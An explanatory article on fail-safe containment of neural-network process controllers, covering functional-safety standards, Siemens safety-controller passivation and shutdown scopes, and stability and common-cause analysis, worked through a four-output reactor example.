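# Fail-safe containment of learned controllers whose errors spread across outputs

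## What does it mean for a controller to fail safely?

A controller reads measurements from a machine or an industrial process and sends commands that keep it working as intended. It fails safely if, when it can no longer do that job, the machine or process still ends up in a condition that harms nobody. Engineers in the chemical, oil and power industries have long built equipment that does this, often by simple means: a spring closes a valve when the control signal disappears, or a relay opens and cuts power to a heater. This discipline is called functional safety, and much of its vocabulary comes from two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers every industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both date from a time when engineers wrote a controller's logic by hand. The vocabulary fits less well for a learned controller, which is trained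 on data to turn measurements into commands, so this section covers hand-written controllers first.

### Running a plant and protecting it

Control works in a loop. A sensor measures something about the plant, such as temperature. The controller compares the reading with the wanted value and computes a command. An output channel, the line from the controller to one piece of equipment, carries that command to an actuator such as a valve or motor. The actuator changes the plant, and the sensor measures the result.

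Most process plants have a second system beside this loop. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), a word-for-word adoption of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, distinguishes the basic process control system, which makes the plant run as desired, from the safety instrumented system, which takes the plant to a safe state or keeps it there. The safety system has sensors, a "logic solver" that decides what to do, and final elements that carry out the decision. It usually changes nothing, but if the temperature passes a preset trip point, it overrides normal operation, for example by shutting off the feed.

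The everyday controller and the safety system are kept apart because if they share a valve and it jams, the jam both upsets the process and disables the protection. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore allows such sharing only after an analysis of the added risk. It also lets a designer count an ordinary control system as a layer of protection, but only as reducing risk by a factor of less than 10, unless the designer builds it to the full safety standard.

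A duplicate controller does not necessarily solve the problem. One event can disable several supposedly separate parts, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a consultancy's guide to the revised standard, gives the example of a "hot backup", a second controller ready to take over from the first. Under the revised rules, it does not count as independent of the primary controller, because one cause can disable both.

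### A reactor with four outputs

Suppose two liquids react in a stirred vessel and give off heat. The vessel normally runs at 70 °C, and its contents must never exceed 100 °C. A jacket of cooling water removes the heat. The controller has four outputs: a feed valve that lets in one reactant, a coolant valve, a heater that warms the batch at the start, and an agitator that stirs it.

| Output | Safe position | What happens if signal and power both disappear |
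| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed valve | Closed | Its spring closes it: safe |
| Coolant valve | Open | Safe only if its spring opens it |
| Heater | Off | It goes off: safe |
| Agitator | Running | It stops: unsafe |

Switching everything off is a bad failsafe for this plant. Without stirring, heat no longer moves readily from the middle of the vessel to the cooled wall, and hot spots can form away from the thermometers. Fresh reactant can also collect in an unreacted layer, which then mixes in all at once when the agitator restarts. Whether cooling continues depends on the type of coolant valve. Some valves have a spring that opens them when the signal is lost, but others have a spring that shuts them, so a power cut stops the cooling when it is most needed.

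Under IEC 61511, designers must define the safe state for each safety function in the specification and indicate whether the system acts by supplying energy or by removing it. For equipment that does not go to its safe state when power fails, such as the agitator, the Bureau of Indian Standards text also requires the system to detect a broken circuit, detect a loss of power, and have a supplementary supply such as a battery. "Agitator running" can be a safe state, but keeping it available requires this extra equipment.

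### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) arranges fault, error and failure, which are interchangeable in everyday speech, in a causal chain that computer scientists still use. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong as a result. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. IEC 61511 defines the terms a little differently (an error there is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one), but the order of events is much the same.

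In the reactor, the chain might start with corrosion on a thermometer's terminal, which is the fault. It may have no effect for months, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant during that time. Then damp gets in, and the controller's memory holds 62 °C while the vessel is at 74 °C. This wrong value is an error, but it has not yet done any harm. The controller fails when it computes too small an opening for the coolant valve and sends that command. Its failure is an external fault for the next component, which is how problems spread through a system. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later reading may overwrite the bad value or the program may not use it in that operating mode.

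The chain matters for containment because where an engineer can act depends on which link they have identified. An engineer who knows the fault can isolate the thermometer, but one who sees only the failure has to work backwards from the wrong command to find out what else the same cause has affected.

Safety engineers also sort failures by their cause. Random hardware failures come from wear and degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but the failure rate over many relays is steady enough to use in calculations. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause such as a specification mistake or a software bug, so they recur whenever that cause is recreated. Only changing the design, or whatever else produced them, eliminates them. The Bureau of Indian Standards text states that systematic failures can't be given a statistical rate because the events that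 lead to them can't easily be predicted.

Installing two identical relays protects against one wearing out, but running two identical copies of a faulty program doesn't protect against its faults, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same input. For stubborn development faults, Avižienis and colleagues prescribe separately designed versions of the program. They also observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that only an intricate and rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them. Such faults are systematic but can look random to an operator.

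### Safe is not the same as stopped

IEC 61511 defines a safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved. A note to the definition adds that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and that some safe states last only as long as a person or system keeps controlling the process. Our reactor has a safe state of this second kind. With the feed closed and the coolant open, it is safe only while the agitator turns, and the agitator may need to turn for hours before the contents have finished reacting.

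This is why it helps to distinguish fail-stop from fail-safe, which people often confuse. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting, and fail-safe if, again to an acceptable extent, all its failures are minor, meaning that the harm is of about the same order as the benefit of normal service. For the heater, halting meets both definitions. But a motor drive that halts the agitator cleanly on every fault is fail-stop without being fail-safe, because stopping the agitator endangers the reactor.

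A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a fault, at least for long enough to bring the process to rest. *The Importance of Time*, an introduction to the subject by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives standstill as the typical safe state of a large spinning motor, "unless it's a flying airplane". The reactor's agitator must also keep running after a fault, while two of the other outputs should switch off and one must open fully. A system can also enter what Avižienis and colleagues call a degraded mode, in which some functions have failed but a useful subset still works. A reactor that has stopped taking feed but still cools and stirs is in a degraded mode, and usually a safe one.

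### How reliable, and how fast

No protection works every time. The standards grade a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL, on a scale from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only when something else has gone wrong, the grade corresponds to the average probability that it fails to act when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure when called upon | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function acts continuously |
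| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, and its high-temperature trip fails on 1 call in 200, which puts it in SIL 2. The temperature then runs past the limit about once in 2,000 years (0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year). A plant owner compares that figure with the risk he will tolerate. The SIL applies to the whole function from sensor to valve, so calling a program alone "SIL 2" means little. The arithmetic also relies on hardware failure rates, and the probability in the table reflects little of the risk from systematic faults. The SIL addresses those faults through rules about how people specify, build and check the system. This is a serious gap for a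 learned controller, because the chief worry is a wrong mapping, which is a systematic fault.

The right action can still come too late. Process safety time is the time between a failure and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. Primatech notes that the second edition of IEC 61511 treats it as a property of the process alone, so a faster computer does not lengthen it. Analog Devices quotes a definition from IEC 61508 that ends the interval earlier, at the deadline for completing the protective action. The difference is small for a machine guard but can be large for a hot vessel, which keeps heating for a while after the coolant valve opens.

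Some invented but plausible figures show how the time shrinks. Let the coolant valve jam shut at 70 °C, and let the temperature start to climb at 2 °C a minute. At a constant rate the limit of 100 °C would be fifteen minutes away. But reactions speed up as they get hotter, and a common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles with every 10 °C. The heating rate at temperature *T* is then 2 × 2^((*T* − 70)/10) degrees a minute, and adding up the time spent at each temperature gives

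*t* = (10 / (2 ln 2)) × (1 − 2⁻³) ≈ 6.3 minutes.

The safety system gets only part of that time. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) splits process safety time into the time the process takes to reach the trip point and the time left for the safety function after that. With a trip at 85 °C, the reactor takes about 4.7 minutes to reach the trip point, which leaves about 1.6 minutes for the thermometer's lag, the decision, the movement of the valve and the response of the liquid. Lowering the trip to 80 °C leaves 2.7 minutes but causes more false alarms. Even after the feed closes, the reactant already in the vessel goes on reacting. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of equipment users, adds that the system should be quick enough under worst-case conditions.

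Any scheme that first works out which output is at fault, and only then acts, has to do its thinking inside those 1.6 minutes.

### When the controller is a neural network

A conventional controller for this reactor might have four separate pieces of logic, one for each output, that an engineer can read and test one at a time. A neural-network controller has no such pieces. It multiplies each of the current measurements by weights, adds the results in many different combinations and passes each sum through a simple curve, which gives a new list of numbers. It may repeat this several times. A last round of weighted sums produces all four outputs together, as one joint command at every step: feed opening, coolant opening, heater power and agitator speed. With six measurements and a single middle layer of 64 units, the controller has 708 adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than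 an engineer, sets their values. It starts from arbitrary ones and adjusts them repeatedly, using recorded or simulated operation, until the commands score well by some measure such as closeness to 70 °C. The IEC committee responsible for the general definitions has begun to deal with this kind of software in its draft third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which introduces definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

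A bad mapping in such a network is a systematic fault. The same measurements will produce the same wrong command even when the processor and wiring are sound, so inspecting the hardware will not reveal the fault. It may lie dormant through months of normal operation and become active at some combination of temperature, flow and level that the training data did not contain. The network computes all four commands from the same intermediate values, so a wrong feed command is at least a reason to question the coolant command that arrived with it.

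When a safety system detects a dangerous fault in one of its own subsystems, the Bureau of Indian Standards text allows a safe shutdown of either the whole process or only the part that relies on the faulty subsystem for protection. Industrial controllers offer similar choices for their outputs, from forcing a single channel to a fail-safe value to stopping a whole section of the program. All of these responses depend on a person or diagnostic circuit being able to identify the faulty part.

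Now suppose the learned controller opens the feed valve wide at 88 °C, which is plainly wrong. Closing the feed is an obvious step, but the same network also sets the coolant, heater and agitator, and those three commands may look reasonable. If they stay in force, the plant still depends on a controller that has just proved unreliable. Overriding all four outputs would put a working reactor on full cooling with no feed, and perhaps ruin the batch, because of one bad command. Designers therefore have to decide how much to shut off when nobody can assign the error to one output.

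## How do industrial safety controllers decide how many outputs to shut off?

Usually, an engineer decides in advance how many outputs a safety controller will shut off. The controller has a fixed set of responses to faults, each with its own scope, meaning the number of outputs or the amount of plant it affects. The smallest response replaces the value on one output channel, and the largest stops every safety function in the controller. Which response runs depends on where a built-in check fails and how the engineer divided up the program. The controller does not use the state of the plant to calculate how much of it can safely be shut off.

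Siemens' programming manual *SIMATIC S7 F/FH Systems* (2020) describes in detail five scopes of shutdown for the S7 F/FH family of safety controllers. One processor runs both a standard program for everyday control and a safety program that protects the plant. The field wiring runs to input and output modules, each with several channels. The engineer places a channel driver, a small block of software, in the safety program for every channel in use. The compiler adds a module driver for each module. This driver exchanges messages with the hardware over PROFIsafe, a protocol that guards each message with a checksum, a sequence number and a time limit.

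| Scope | Typical trigger | Safety outputs | What keeps running | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | Broken wire, short circuit | 0 on that channel | Other channels, both programs | Detection by the module, plus the normal response time |
| One module | Lost or damaged messages, module fault | 0 on all its channels | Other modules, both programs | Up to the module's time limit if messages stop |
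| Linked channels | A fault on any channel in the set | 0 on the whole set | Channels outside the set, both programs | About one more program cycle |
| One shutdown group | Corrupted data, code or program sequence | 0 on all the group's outputs | Other groups, standard program | No fixed figure; starts when the check fails |
| All groups | The same faults, if so configured; overload in every case | 0 on all of them | Standard program | Faulty group first, the rest within twice the cycle time limit |

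### One channel

When the wire between an output module and a valve breaks, the module detects the break, and the channel driver replaces the program's command with a fail-safe value of 0. This substitution is called passivation. The other channels keep operating. The driver also sets a flag to mark the value as bad and changes a quality code, so that the rest of the program can tell a substituted 0 from a real one.

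The fail-safe value of a digital output is fixed at 0, which normally means de-energised. This suits the example reactor's feed valve and heater, but the engineer has to wire the agitator through a relay that makes it run when the signal disappears.

Inputs allow more choice. A passivated digital input reads 0, but for an analog input the engineer can set a substitute value or keep the last valid reading, which is the factory setting. That setting is poor for the reactor's thermometer, because the program would keep receiving 70 °C while the vessel heated up. A substitute value above the trip point would be safer, because losing the thermometer would then trip the reactor.

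The controller can trace these faults to one channel because it checks the current on each channel. Many sensors report a measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. By default, the channel driver treats any current outside 3.6 to 21 milliamps as a channel fault, so it immediately detects a broken wire, which carries no current. But the corroded thermometer that reads 62 °C instead of 74 °C passes this check. If it covers 0 to 150 °C, the two temperatures correspond to 10.6 and 11.9 milliamps, both well inside the permitted band.

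A second sensor helps to expose such an error. When an engineer installs inputs in pairs, the driver can compare them and report a discrepancy that lasts longer than a set time. For on/off sensors, it marks the one reading 0 as suspect, on the assumption that a faulty fail-safe sensor reads 0. The report is for maintenance staff and does not itself passivate anything.

Single-channel passivation also depends on the hardware. Siemens' own output modules support it, but with general-purpose PROFIsafe devices, a program's request to passivate one output sets every output on the device to 0. The status flags of the other channel drivers do not reliably show this unless the engineer sends every driver the same request. An engineer who expected to passivate only one channel could therefore shut off more of the plant than intended, and the program might not detect it.

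### One module

All channels on a module share one stream of messages. If the messages stop or arrive damaged, the program has no trustworthy value for any of those channels, so the system passivates the whole module.

Siemens lists a faulty network connection, a time limit that is too short, invalid settings, an internal fault in the module and an internal fault in the processor as possible causes of a timeout. The diagnostic information looks much the same for each and places the fault only somewhere on the link, so the response has to cover everything that uses the link. The processor cannot send a 0 over a failed cable, so the module needs its own timer, which switches its outputs off when valid messages stop arriving.

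The engineer sets that time limit, which also affects how a module recovers from a power loss. If a module loses power for longer than the limit, the system registers a communication error and keeps the module passivated. If the power returns sooner, the module may go back to normal values on its own, even if the engineer configured it to require an operator's approval first. Siemens warns that where this is unacceptable, the plant needs extra logic to block the automatic return.

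### Channels that an engineer has linked

Sometimes a fault on one channel means that another should be shut off too. In the reactor, an engineer might want the heater off whenever the feed valve's channel fails. The system cannot detect this dependency from the wiring, so the engineer has to program it, using what Siemens calls group passivation.

Each channel driver has an output, PASS_OUT, which becomes 1 when a fault passivates the channel, and an input, PASS_ON, which passivates the channel on request. The engineer feeds the PASS_OUT signals of the whole set into an OR block and connects the result to every PASS_ON, so a fault on any one channel shuts off the set. The output drivers run after the logic in each program cycle, so a fault on an output normally reaches the OR block in the next cycle.

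A driver does not raise PASS_OUT when a PASS_ON request is the only reason for its passivation. If it did, the feed valve and heater in this loop would each keep the other shut off, and neither could recover after the repair.

The engineer can connect PASS_ON to any condition in the safety program, such as a high temperature or a combination of measurements, so it can shut off outputs without a hardware fault. The engineer still needs to know the plant to choose which outputs to shut off, since shutting off one of several coupled outputs can be more dangerous than shutting off none.

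### Faults that belong to no channel

Some faults are in the safety program itself. Siemens calls the response an F-STOP. It applies when the program has detected a safety-related fault but cannot output fail-safe values in the ordinary way. The triggers are corrupted data, code or program sequence, and processor faults.

An F-STOP shuts down at least one whole shutdown group, never just one channel. A shutdown group is a self-contained part of the safety program that runs and shuts down as one unit. The manual gives no reason for this rule, but the data format may explain it. The safety program stores each value in a structure with several components. The engineer may use only the value itself, not the other components. One of these is named COMPLEM and appears to hold a complementary form of the value for checking. When a block detects an error in this format, it triggers an F-STOP.

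Such a mismatch proves that something damaged a value, but does not identify the cause. A memory cell may have failed, another piece of software may have written to the wrong place, or the processor may have made a mistake, and any of these could have damaged the neighbouring values too. Passivating one channel would also mean relying on the damaged program to pick the right channel and send the 0. If the program sequence is wrong, some of the blocks may not have run. The group is the smallest unit that the controller can stop without trusting anything inside it.

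The engineer chooses between two settings for an F-STOP. In a partial shutdown, only the group with the fault stops. In a full shutdown, that group stops first and all the others follow within twice the monitoring time of the slowest cyclic task. The default monitoring time is 3 seconds, so the other groups can take up to 6 seconds to stop. The reactor could tolerate that delay within its 1.6 minutes, but a fast machine press could not. Siemens tells users to check whether the default suits their process.

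Full shutdown is the default on the block that controls an F-STOP. It is the cautious choice if damage may have spread, but it also removes protection from parts of the plant that had no fault. For instance, if one group detects gas leaks, a corrupted value in an unrelated group leaves the plant without gas detection. A partial shutdown avoids that, but it requires trusting the boundary between groups on a processor that has just malfunctioned.

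Siemens specifies a full shutdown when the processor is overloaded, whatever setting the engineer has chosen. The processor calls each cyclic task at a fixed interval, say every 100 milliseconds. If the work takes 130 milliseconds, the next call comes due before the last one has finished. All the groups share the processor's time, so one group may run late because another took too long. The cause may also lie outside the safety program. Siemens advises engineers to run safety code before standard code when the two share a cycle, because the standard code would otherwise lengthen the response time. A late program also makes every timer and deadline in the safety functions unreliable, including those in functions that have so far run on time.

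A second processor can avoid some of these stops. In the redundant version of the system, if the active processor has a fault, the standby takes over and the safety program keeps running while the first processor drops out to test itself. If the fault occurs in both processors, the safety program goes to F-STOP immediately.

### Keeping the groups apart

By default, all the safety code in one cyclic task forms a single shutdown group. The engineer can split it by placing a marker block in the running order, up to 110 groups in the controller. A partial shutdown is only useful if the groups still running don't depend on the one that stopped.

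All the channel drivers for one module must be in the same group because the module has a single driver for its messages. If two groups shared that driver, stopping one group would disrupt the outputs of the other.

The other rule is that an engineer may not connect a block in one group directly to a block in another, and the compiler rejects any attempt. The values have to pass through a pair of special blocks, one for sending and one for receiving, which carry either five decimal numbers or ten on/off values. The receiving block has a time limit, so it can detect that the sender has stopped. Similar blocks link two separate controllers, and for these the engineer also enters a substitute for every value, which the receiver uses until the link recovers. Between groups in the same controller, the received data returns to live values automatically.

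The substitute values need to be chosen as carefully as the outputs' safe states. For example, if a storage tank's group receives a signal showing whether the reactor is ready for more reactant, the substitute should be "not ready". If it were "ready", the pump could keep running after the reactor's protection had stopped.

The boundaries between these groups exist in software. The groups still share a processor, a power supply and a clock, so a common-cause failure can spread across them, as overload does.

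### What carries on after a safety stop

The standard program keeps running during an F-STOP, even a full one, so operators keep their displays and the everyday controller can still manage equipment that isn't involved in the fault. But this also creates two problems.

When a group stops, the standard program keeps the last valid values it received from that group, so a screen could still show 71 °C long after the real temperature has changed. The channel drivers mark their values as invalid, but this helps only if the standard program checks those marks.

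An F-STOP switches off only the outputs on the safety modules. If the everyday controller drives the feed valve through an ordinary output, that command stays active. The safety system therefore needs its own way to close the feed, such as a separate shut-off valve or a solenoid that cuts the air supply to the control valve.

The rules are stricter for data going from the standard program to the safety program. The engineer has to pass the data through a conversion block and then add a plausibility check, the simplest being fixed upper and lower limits. Siemens concedes that some values have no sufficiently simple check. A learned controller running outside the safety program would have to send its commands through the same conversion and check, and limits on each command would allow any combination of four values that were each in range.

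### Bringing outputs back

Reintegration, the return from fail-safe values to normal ones, can be more dangerous than the shutdown. If the program has been computing "open" for a feed valve during the shutdown, the valve will open as soon as its channel is reintegrated.

For an ordinary channel or module fault, the engineer chooses whether normal operation resumes automatically or only after a person acknowledges the fault. The drivers for digital outputs resume automatically by default, but Siemens permits this only where it is safe for the process. Communication errors always require acknowledgement through an operator's action, not a program-generated signal.

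After a fault is repaired, output modules have to run test signals through their circuits, so it may be minutes before the fault can be acknowledged and the outputs can return. The driver sets a signal when it is ready for the acknowledgement. A channel that was off only because of a PASS_ON request comes back when the request ends, without a separate acknowledgement.

To acknowledge from an operator's screen using the standard block, the operator enters a 6 and then, within a time window, a 9. Siemens forbids engineers to trigger both entries with one action, because the screen is not a fail-safe device and could send a single number by mistake. A physical button does nothing if it connects to a module that has been passivated, and the only remedy is then to stop and restart the processor. The manual recommends providing a second way to acknowledge through the operator's screen.

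Restarting after an F-STOP takes more work. Someone has to remove the cause and trigger a restart. The stopped groups then restart from their initial values, which can take several seconds, but groups that still have a fault stay stopped. The affected modules also need an acknowledgement. After a full stop and restart of the processor, however, the system reintegrates the modules automatically and loses its saved error information.

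When the program restarts from initial values, it loses the data it held before the stop, which may include the record that the reactor tripped on high temperature. Where this loss matters, the engineer has to add a restart lock. The F_START block signals a restart, a memory element stores the signal, and the stored signal keeps the outputs passivated through PASS_ON until an operator releases them.

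### How general is this?

According to Siemens' *Safety Engineering in SIMATIC S7* (2013), its sister system for factory machinery, S7 Distributed Safety, also lets users passivate related channels together, choose automatic or manual reintegration, and check whether a value is real or a substitute. But its safety program has at most two runtime groups that exchange data, so users have much less room to divide a plant into small parts.

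ABB's AC500-S safety controller follows a similar order. It can passivate a single channel or a whole module, and it has signals for requesting and acknowledging their return to service. A serious fault in its safety processor triggers SAFE STOP, a state in which the output modules fall back to their safe values. The two makers' designs are similar partly because both use PROFIsafe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent designs would be. The finer choice of shutdown groups is more specific to S7 F/FH.

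### Two faults in the reactor

Suppose each of the reactor's four actuators has a digital safety output. A 1 lets the everyday controller's command through, and a 0 forces the actuator into its safe position. All four outputs are on one Siemens module and in one shutdown group. The feed and heater outputs also form a set for group passivation. A second shutdown group protects the tank that supplies the reactant.

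If the wire to the feed valve's safety output breaks, the valve loses its signal and its spring closes it before the program acts. The module then detects the break, the channel driver writes 0, and PASS_OUT turns to 1. In the next cycle, the OR block passivates the heater. The coolant valve and the agitator stay under normal control, and the tank's group is unaffected. The reactor has lost its feed but can keep the existing batch at temperature as long as the reaction gives off enough heat.

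An electrician repairs the wire. The module tests the circuit, perhaps for a few minutes, and then the driver signals that it is ready. An operator checks the vessel and acknowledges. The feed valve's channel returns to normal, and the heater's follows about a cycle later. The feed channel waits for the operator because the engineer set it to require an acknowledgement. With the default setting, the feed valve could have reopened while the electrician was still beside it.

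If a memory fault flips one bit in the stored trip temperature, the block that reads the value finds the format error at the next cycle and triggers an F-STOP. It is not known which of the four outputs the error would have affected, and the controller does not check, so all four go to 0. The reactor stops taking feed, cools fully and keeps stirring, which is safe but may spoil the batch.

With partial shutdown, the tank's group keeps working. Its receiving block times out and substitutes "not ready" for the reactor's signal, and the pump stops under normal control. With full shutdown, the tank's safety outputs also go to 0, within 6 seconds at the default setting. In both cases the operator gets a message, and the standard program keeps showing the last temperature it received. To restart, staff have to deal with the memory fault, trigger the restart, wait for the program to initialise, acknowledge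 the module and release the restart lock.

A learned controller that opens the feed wide in an overheating vessel would trigger neither sequence, because these checks test whether the controller runs its program as written, not whether the program is right. A hand-written program with a trip temperature mistyped as 185 °C instead of 85 °C would also pass them. The corrupted trip temperature is still the closer precedent for the network's mistake, since no channel is at fault. But the engineer would need to connect some other detector for the mistake to the PASS_ON inputs and decide beforehand which of the four outputs it should shut off.

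## When is it safe to shut off only some outputs?

Shutting off only some of a controller's outputs is safe when four conditions hold together:

1. A detector notices the fault early enough for the response to finish before harm occurs.
2. The diagnosis picks out the right output or outputs.
3. The fault does not spread to the outputs left in service, and its cause has not already reached them.
4. The outputs left in service can keep the plant safe without the others.

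The list combines requirements that the safety and control literature mostly treats separately, and it does not come from any one standard. The broken feed-valve wire meets all four conditions, because the module detects the break at once, the current shows which channel it is on, the other channels have their own circuits, and the reactor is safe without feed. The corrupted trip temperature does not meet the diagnosis condition, because nobody can tell which output it would have affected.

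Stopping the whole plant requires less than shutting off only some outputs. The fault must be detected in time and the plant must be safe when stopped, but nobody has to find the faulty output first. Suppose each of the four conditions for a partial shutoff holds for 99 faults in 100, independently of the others. All four then hold for 0.99⁴, or about 96 faults in 100, so a partial shutoff fails for about 4 in 100, which is only good enough for SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, each condition would have to hold for about 399 faults in 400. Real conditions are not independent, because a fault that spreads is usually also harder to trace, but the calculation shows how quickly small chances of failure add up.

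### What the reactor can do without

Passivating the reactor's coolant channel is harmless if a spring then opens the valve. The dangerous case is a coolant valve that sticks shut, or a failure of the water supply. Let the reaction give off 200 kW, and let the vessel and its contents take up 8,000 kJ for each degree of warming, which is roughly the figure for two tonnes of water. Without cooling, the temperature rises by

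200 / 8,000 = 0.025 K per second, or 1.5 K a minute.

At that rate, the vessel would take 20 minutes to heat through the 30 K margin below the limit, but a reaction that speeds up with heat leaves less time. If the reaction rate doubles for every 10 °C, as before, the vessel reaches the limit in about 8.4 minutes, only 2.2 minutes after passing a trip point of 85 °C.

None of the other three outputs can remove the heat, but the feed valve can stop new reactant from adding to it, so it must also close when the coolant output is lost. Closing the feed is enough only if the vessel holds little unreacted material. Warming the contents by 30 K, to 100 °C, takes 240 MJ, which the reaction gives off in 20 minutes at 200 kW. If the vessel holds less than 20 minutes' worth of unreacted feed when the cooling fails, the temperature stays below 100 °C even if all of it reacts and no heat escapes. If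 the feed closes only at 85 °C, the limit falls to 10 minutes' worth. A process that lets more reactant build up needs another protection, such as a second source of cooling.

The same reasoning gives a smallest safe response for each way of losing an output:

| What happens | What else has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| Feed valve closes | Nothing at once; the cooling has to ease off as the reaction dies down |
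| Feed valve sticks open | A separate valve shuts the feed line; coolant opens fully, heater goes off |
| Coolant valve sticks shut | Feed closes, heater goes off, agitator keeps running |
| Heater goes off | Nothing |
| Heater sticks on | A separate switch cuts its power; coolant opens further |
| Agitator stops | Feed closes, coolant opens fully, heater goes off |

Which outputs to shut off depends on which output fails and the position it fails in. The feed has to close if the coolant is lost, but the coolant valve's safety output doesn't need to change if the feed is lost. Group passivation with a shared OR block would shut off the whole group whichever output failed. A better design for the reactor sends a signal only from the coolant channel to the feed channel. It also needs a flow meter or position switch on the coolant line, because a channel driver that checks only the wiring will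 not detect a stuck valve.

### Stability when one loop drops out

Besides enough cooling, a partial shutdown requires the remaining loops to be stable, meaning that a small disturbance dies away instead of growing. Control engineers call this property integrity, which Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, define as the system staying stable while individual controllers go in and out of service or actuators reach the end of their range. Passivating an output takes its loop out of service, and so does a fully open coolant valve, because the controller can no longer increase the flow.

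A standard test for trouble is the relative gain array, which Bristol introduced in 1966. It compares how strongly an actuator moves "its" measurement in two situations: with the other loops switched off, and with the other loops working perfectly. The relative gain is the first figure divided by the second. Take a plant with two actuators, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and two measurements, *y*₁ and *y*₂, all counted as deviations from normal:

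*y*₁ = *u*₁ + 2*u*₂

*y*₂ = 2*u*₁ + *u*₂

The table of gains is therefore [[1, 2], [2, 1]]. Let *u*₁ control *y*₁ and *u*₂ control *y*₂. With the second loop off, raising *u*₁ by 1 raises *y*₁ by 1. With the second loop on, *u*₂ has to move by −2 to keep *y*₂ at zero, and *y*₁ changes by 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3. The relative gain is 1/(−3), or −1/3. For any plant of this size the general formula gives the same answer:

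λ₁₁ = 1 / (1 − *g*₁₂*g*₂₁ / (*g*₁₁*g*₂₂)) = 1 / (1 − 4) = −1/3,

where *g*₁₂ is the effect of the second actuator on the first measurement, and so on.

The minus sign means that the actuator's effect reverses when the other loop comes on. What follows from this is quite specific. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's theorem covers a stable plant with a separate controller for each measurement. Every controller has integral action, which means that it keeps moving its actuator until the steady error is gone, and the response of each loop has to fade at very high frequencies. If one of the pairings has a negative relative gain at steady state, then at least one of these statements is true:

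- The system is unstable with all its loops working.
- The loop with the negative relative gain is unstable when it works alone.
- The system becomes unstable when that loop is opened.

A plant with a negative value may therefore run well and fail only when somebody takes a loop out of service.

The two-actuator plant shows how. Let each controller move its actuator at a speed proportional to the error, with strengths *k*₁ and *k*₂:

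d*u*₁/d*t* = −*k*₁*y*₁ and d*u*₂/d*t* = −*k*₂*y*₂.

Each loop on its own is stable only if its *k* is positive. With both loops on, the plant is stable only if *k*₁ + *k*₂ is positive and *k*₁*k*₂ is negative, so one of the strengths must be negative. An engineer who tunes the plant with both loops on might settle on *k*₁ = 2 and *k*₂ = −1, and the plant would run steadily. Passivating only the first output, by holding *u*₁ at zero, would then cause a runaway, because the remaining loop follows d*u*₂/d*t* = *u*₂ and any deviation doubles every 0.7 units of time.

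Swapping the pairs so that *u*₁ controls *y*₂ and *u*₂ controls *y*₁ fixes this, because both relative gains become 4/3. For a two-by-two plant, a positive value guarantees that some pair of integral controllers can tolerate losing either loop, but not that the installed pair can. It is harder to show that a larger plant can tolerate losing a loop. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a four-by-four example in which every chosen pairing has a positive relative gain, but the plant still fails a stricter test based on determinants. In their model of a refinery's catalytic cracker, with three actuators and three measurements, only one of the six possible pairings avoids a negative value.

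Industry used the relative gain array for years on mostly empirical grounds. In a Caltech thesis, Grosdidier (1986) derived rigorous links between the array and closed-loop stability, so the case for avoiding negative pairings is strong. That case does not carry over directly to a learned controller, because a neural network that sets every output together has no separate loops to pair and usually no guaranteed integral action. The array cannot show whether the reactor would stay stable if only three of the network's four commands were applied.

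The definition of integrity still applies, and engineers can test for it in simulation. A controller with four outputs can lose some but not all of them in 14 ways. For each, engineers can hold the lost outputs at their fail-safe values and let the network set the rest. If the training data never included such cases, the network has learned to set its coolant command only for conditions in which its feed command also takes effect.

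### One cause, several failures

Shutting off only the failed output assumes that the cause of the failure has not affected the others. For example, if wet instrument air jams the feed valve, a coolant valve on the same air supply may already be sticking.

Reliability engineers measure common-cause failure with the beta factor, β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, defines β as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common-cause failure. If a component's failure rate is λ, it fails alone at rate (1 − β)λ and in common-cause failures at rate βλ.

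Take two shut-off valves in series on the feed line, either of which can stop the flow. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until somebody tests the valves, and let τ be the time between tests. At time *t* after a test, one valve has failed with a probability of about λ*t*, which averages λτ/2 over the interval. The probability that both have failed independently is about (λ*t*)², which averages (λτ)²/3. A common cause disables both at once, so its contribution has the single-valve form. Adding the two parts gives the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

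PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

exida's *Frequently Asked Question*, a support page from a safety consultancy, gives the same formula for any pair of channels in which one is enough to do the job. With a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the results are:

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | SIL range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One valve | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
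| Two valves, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
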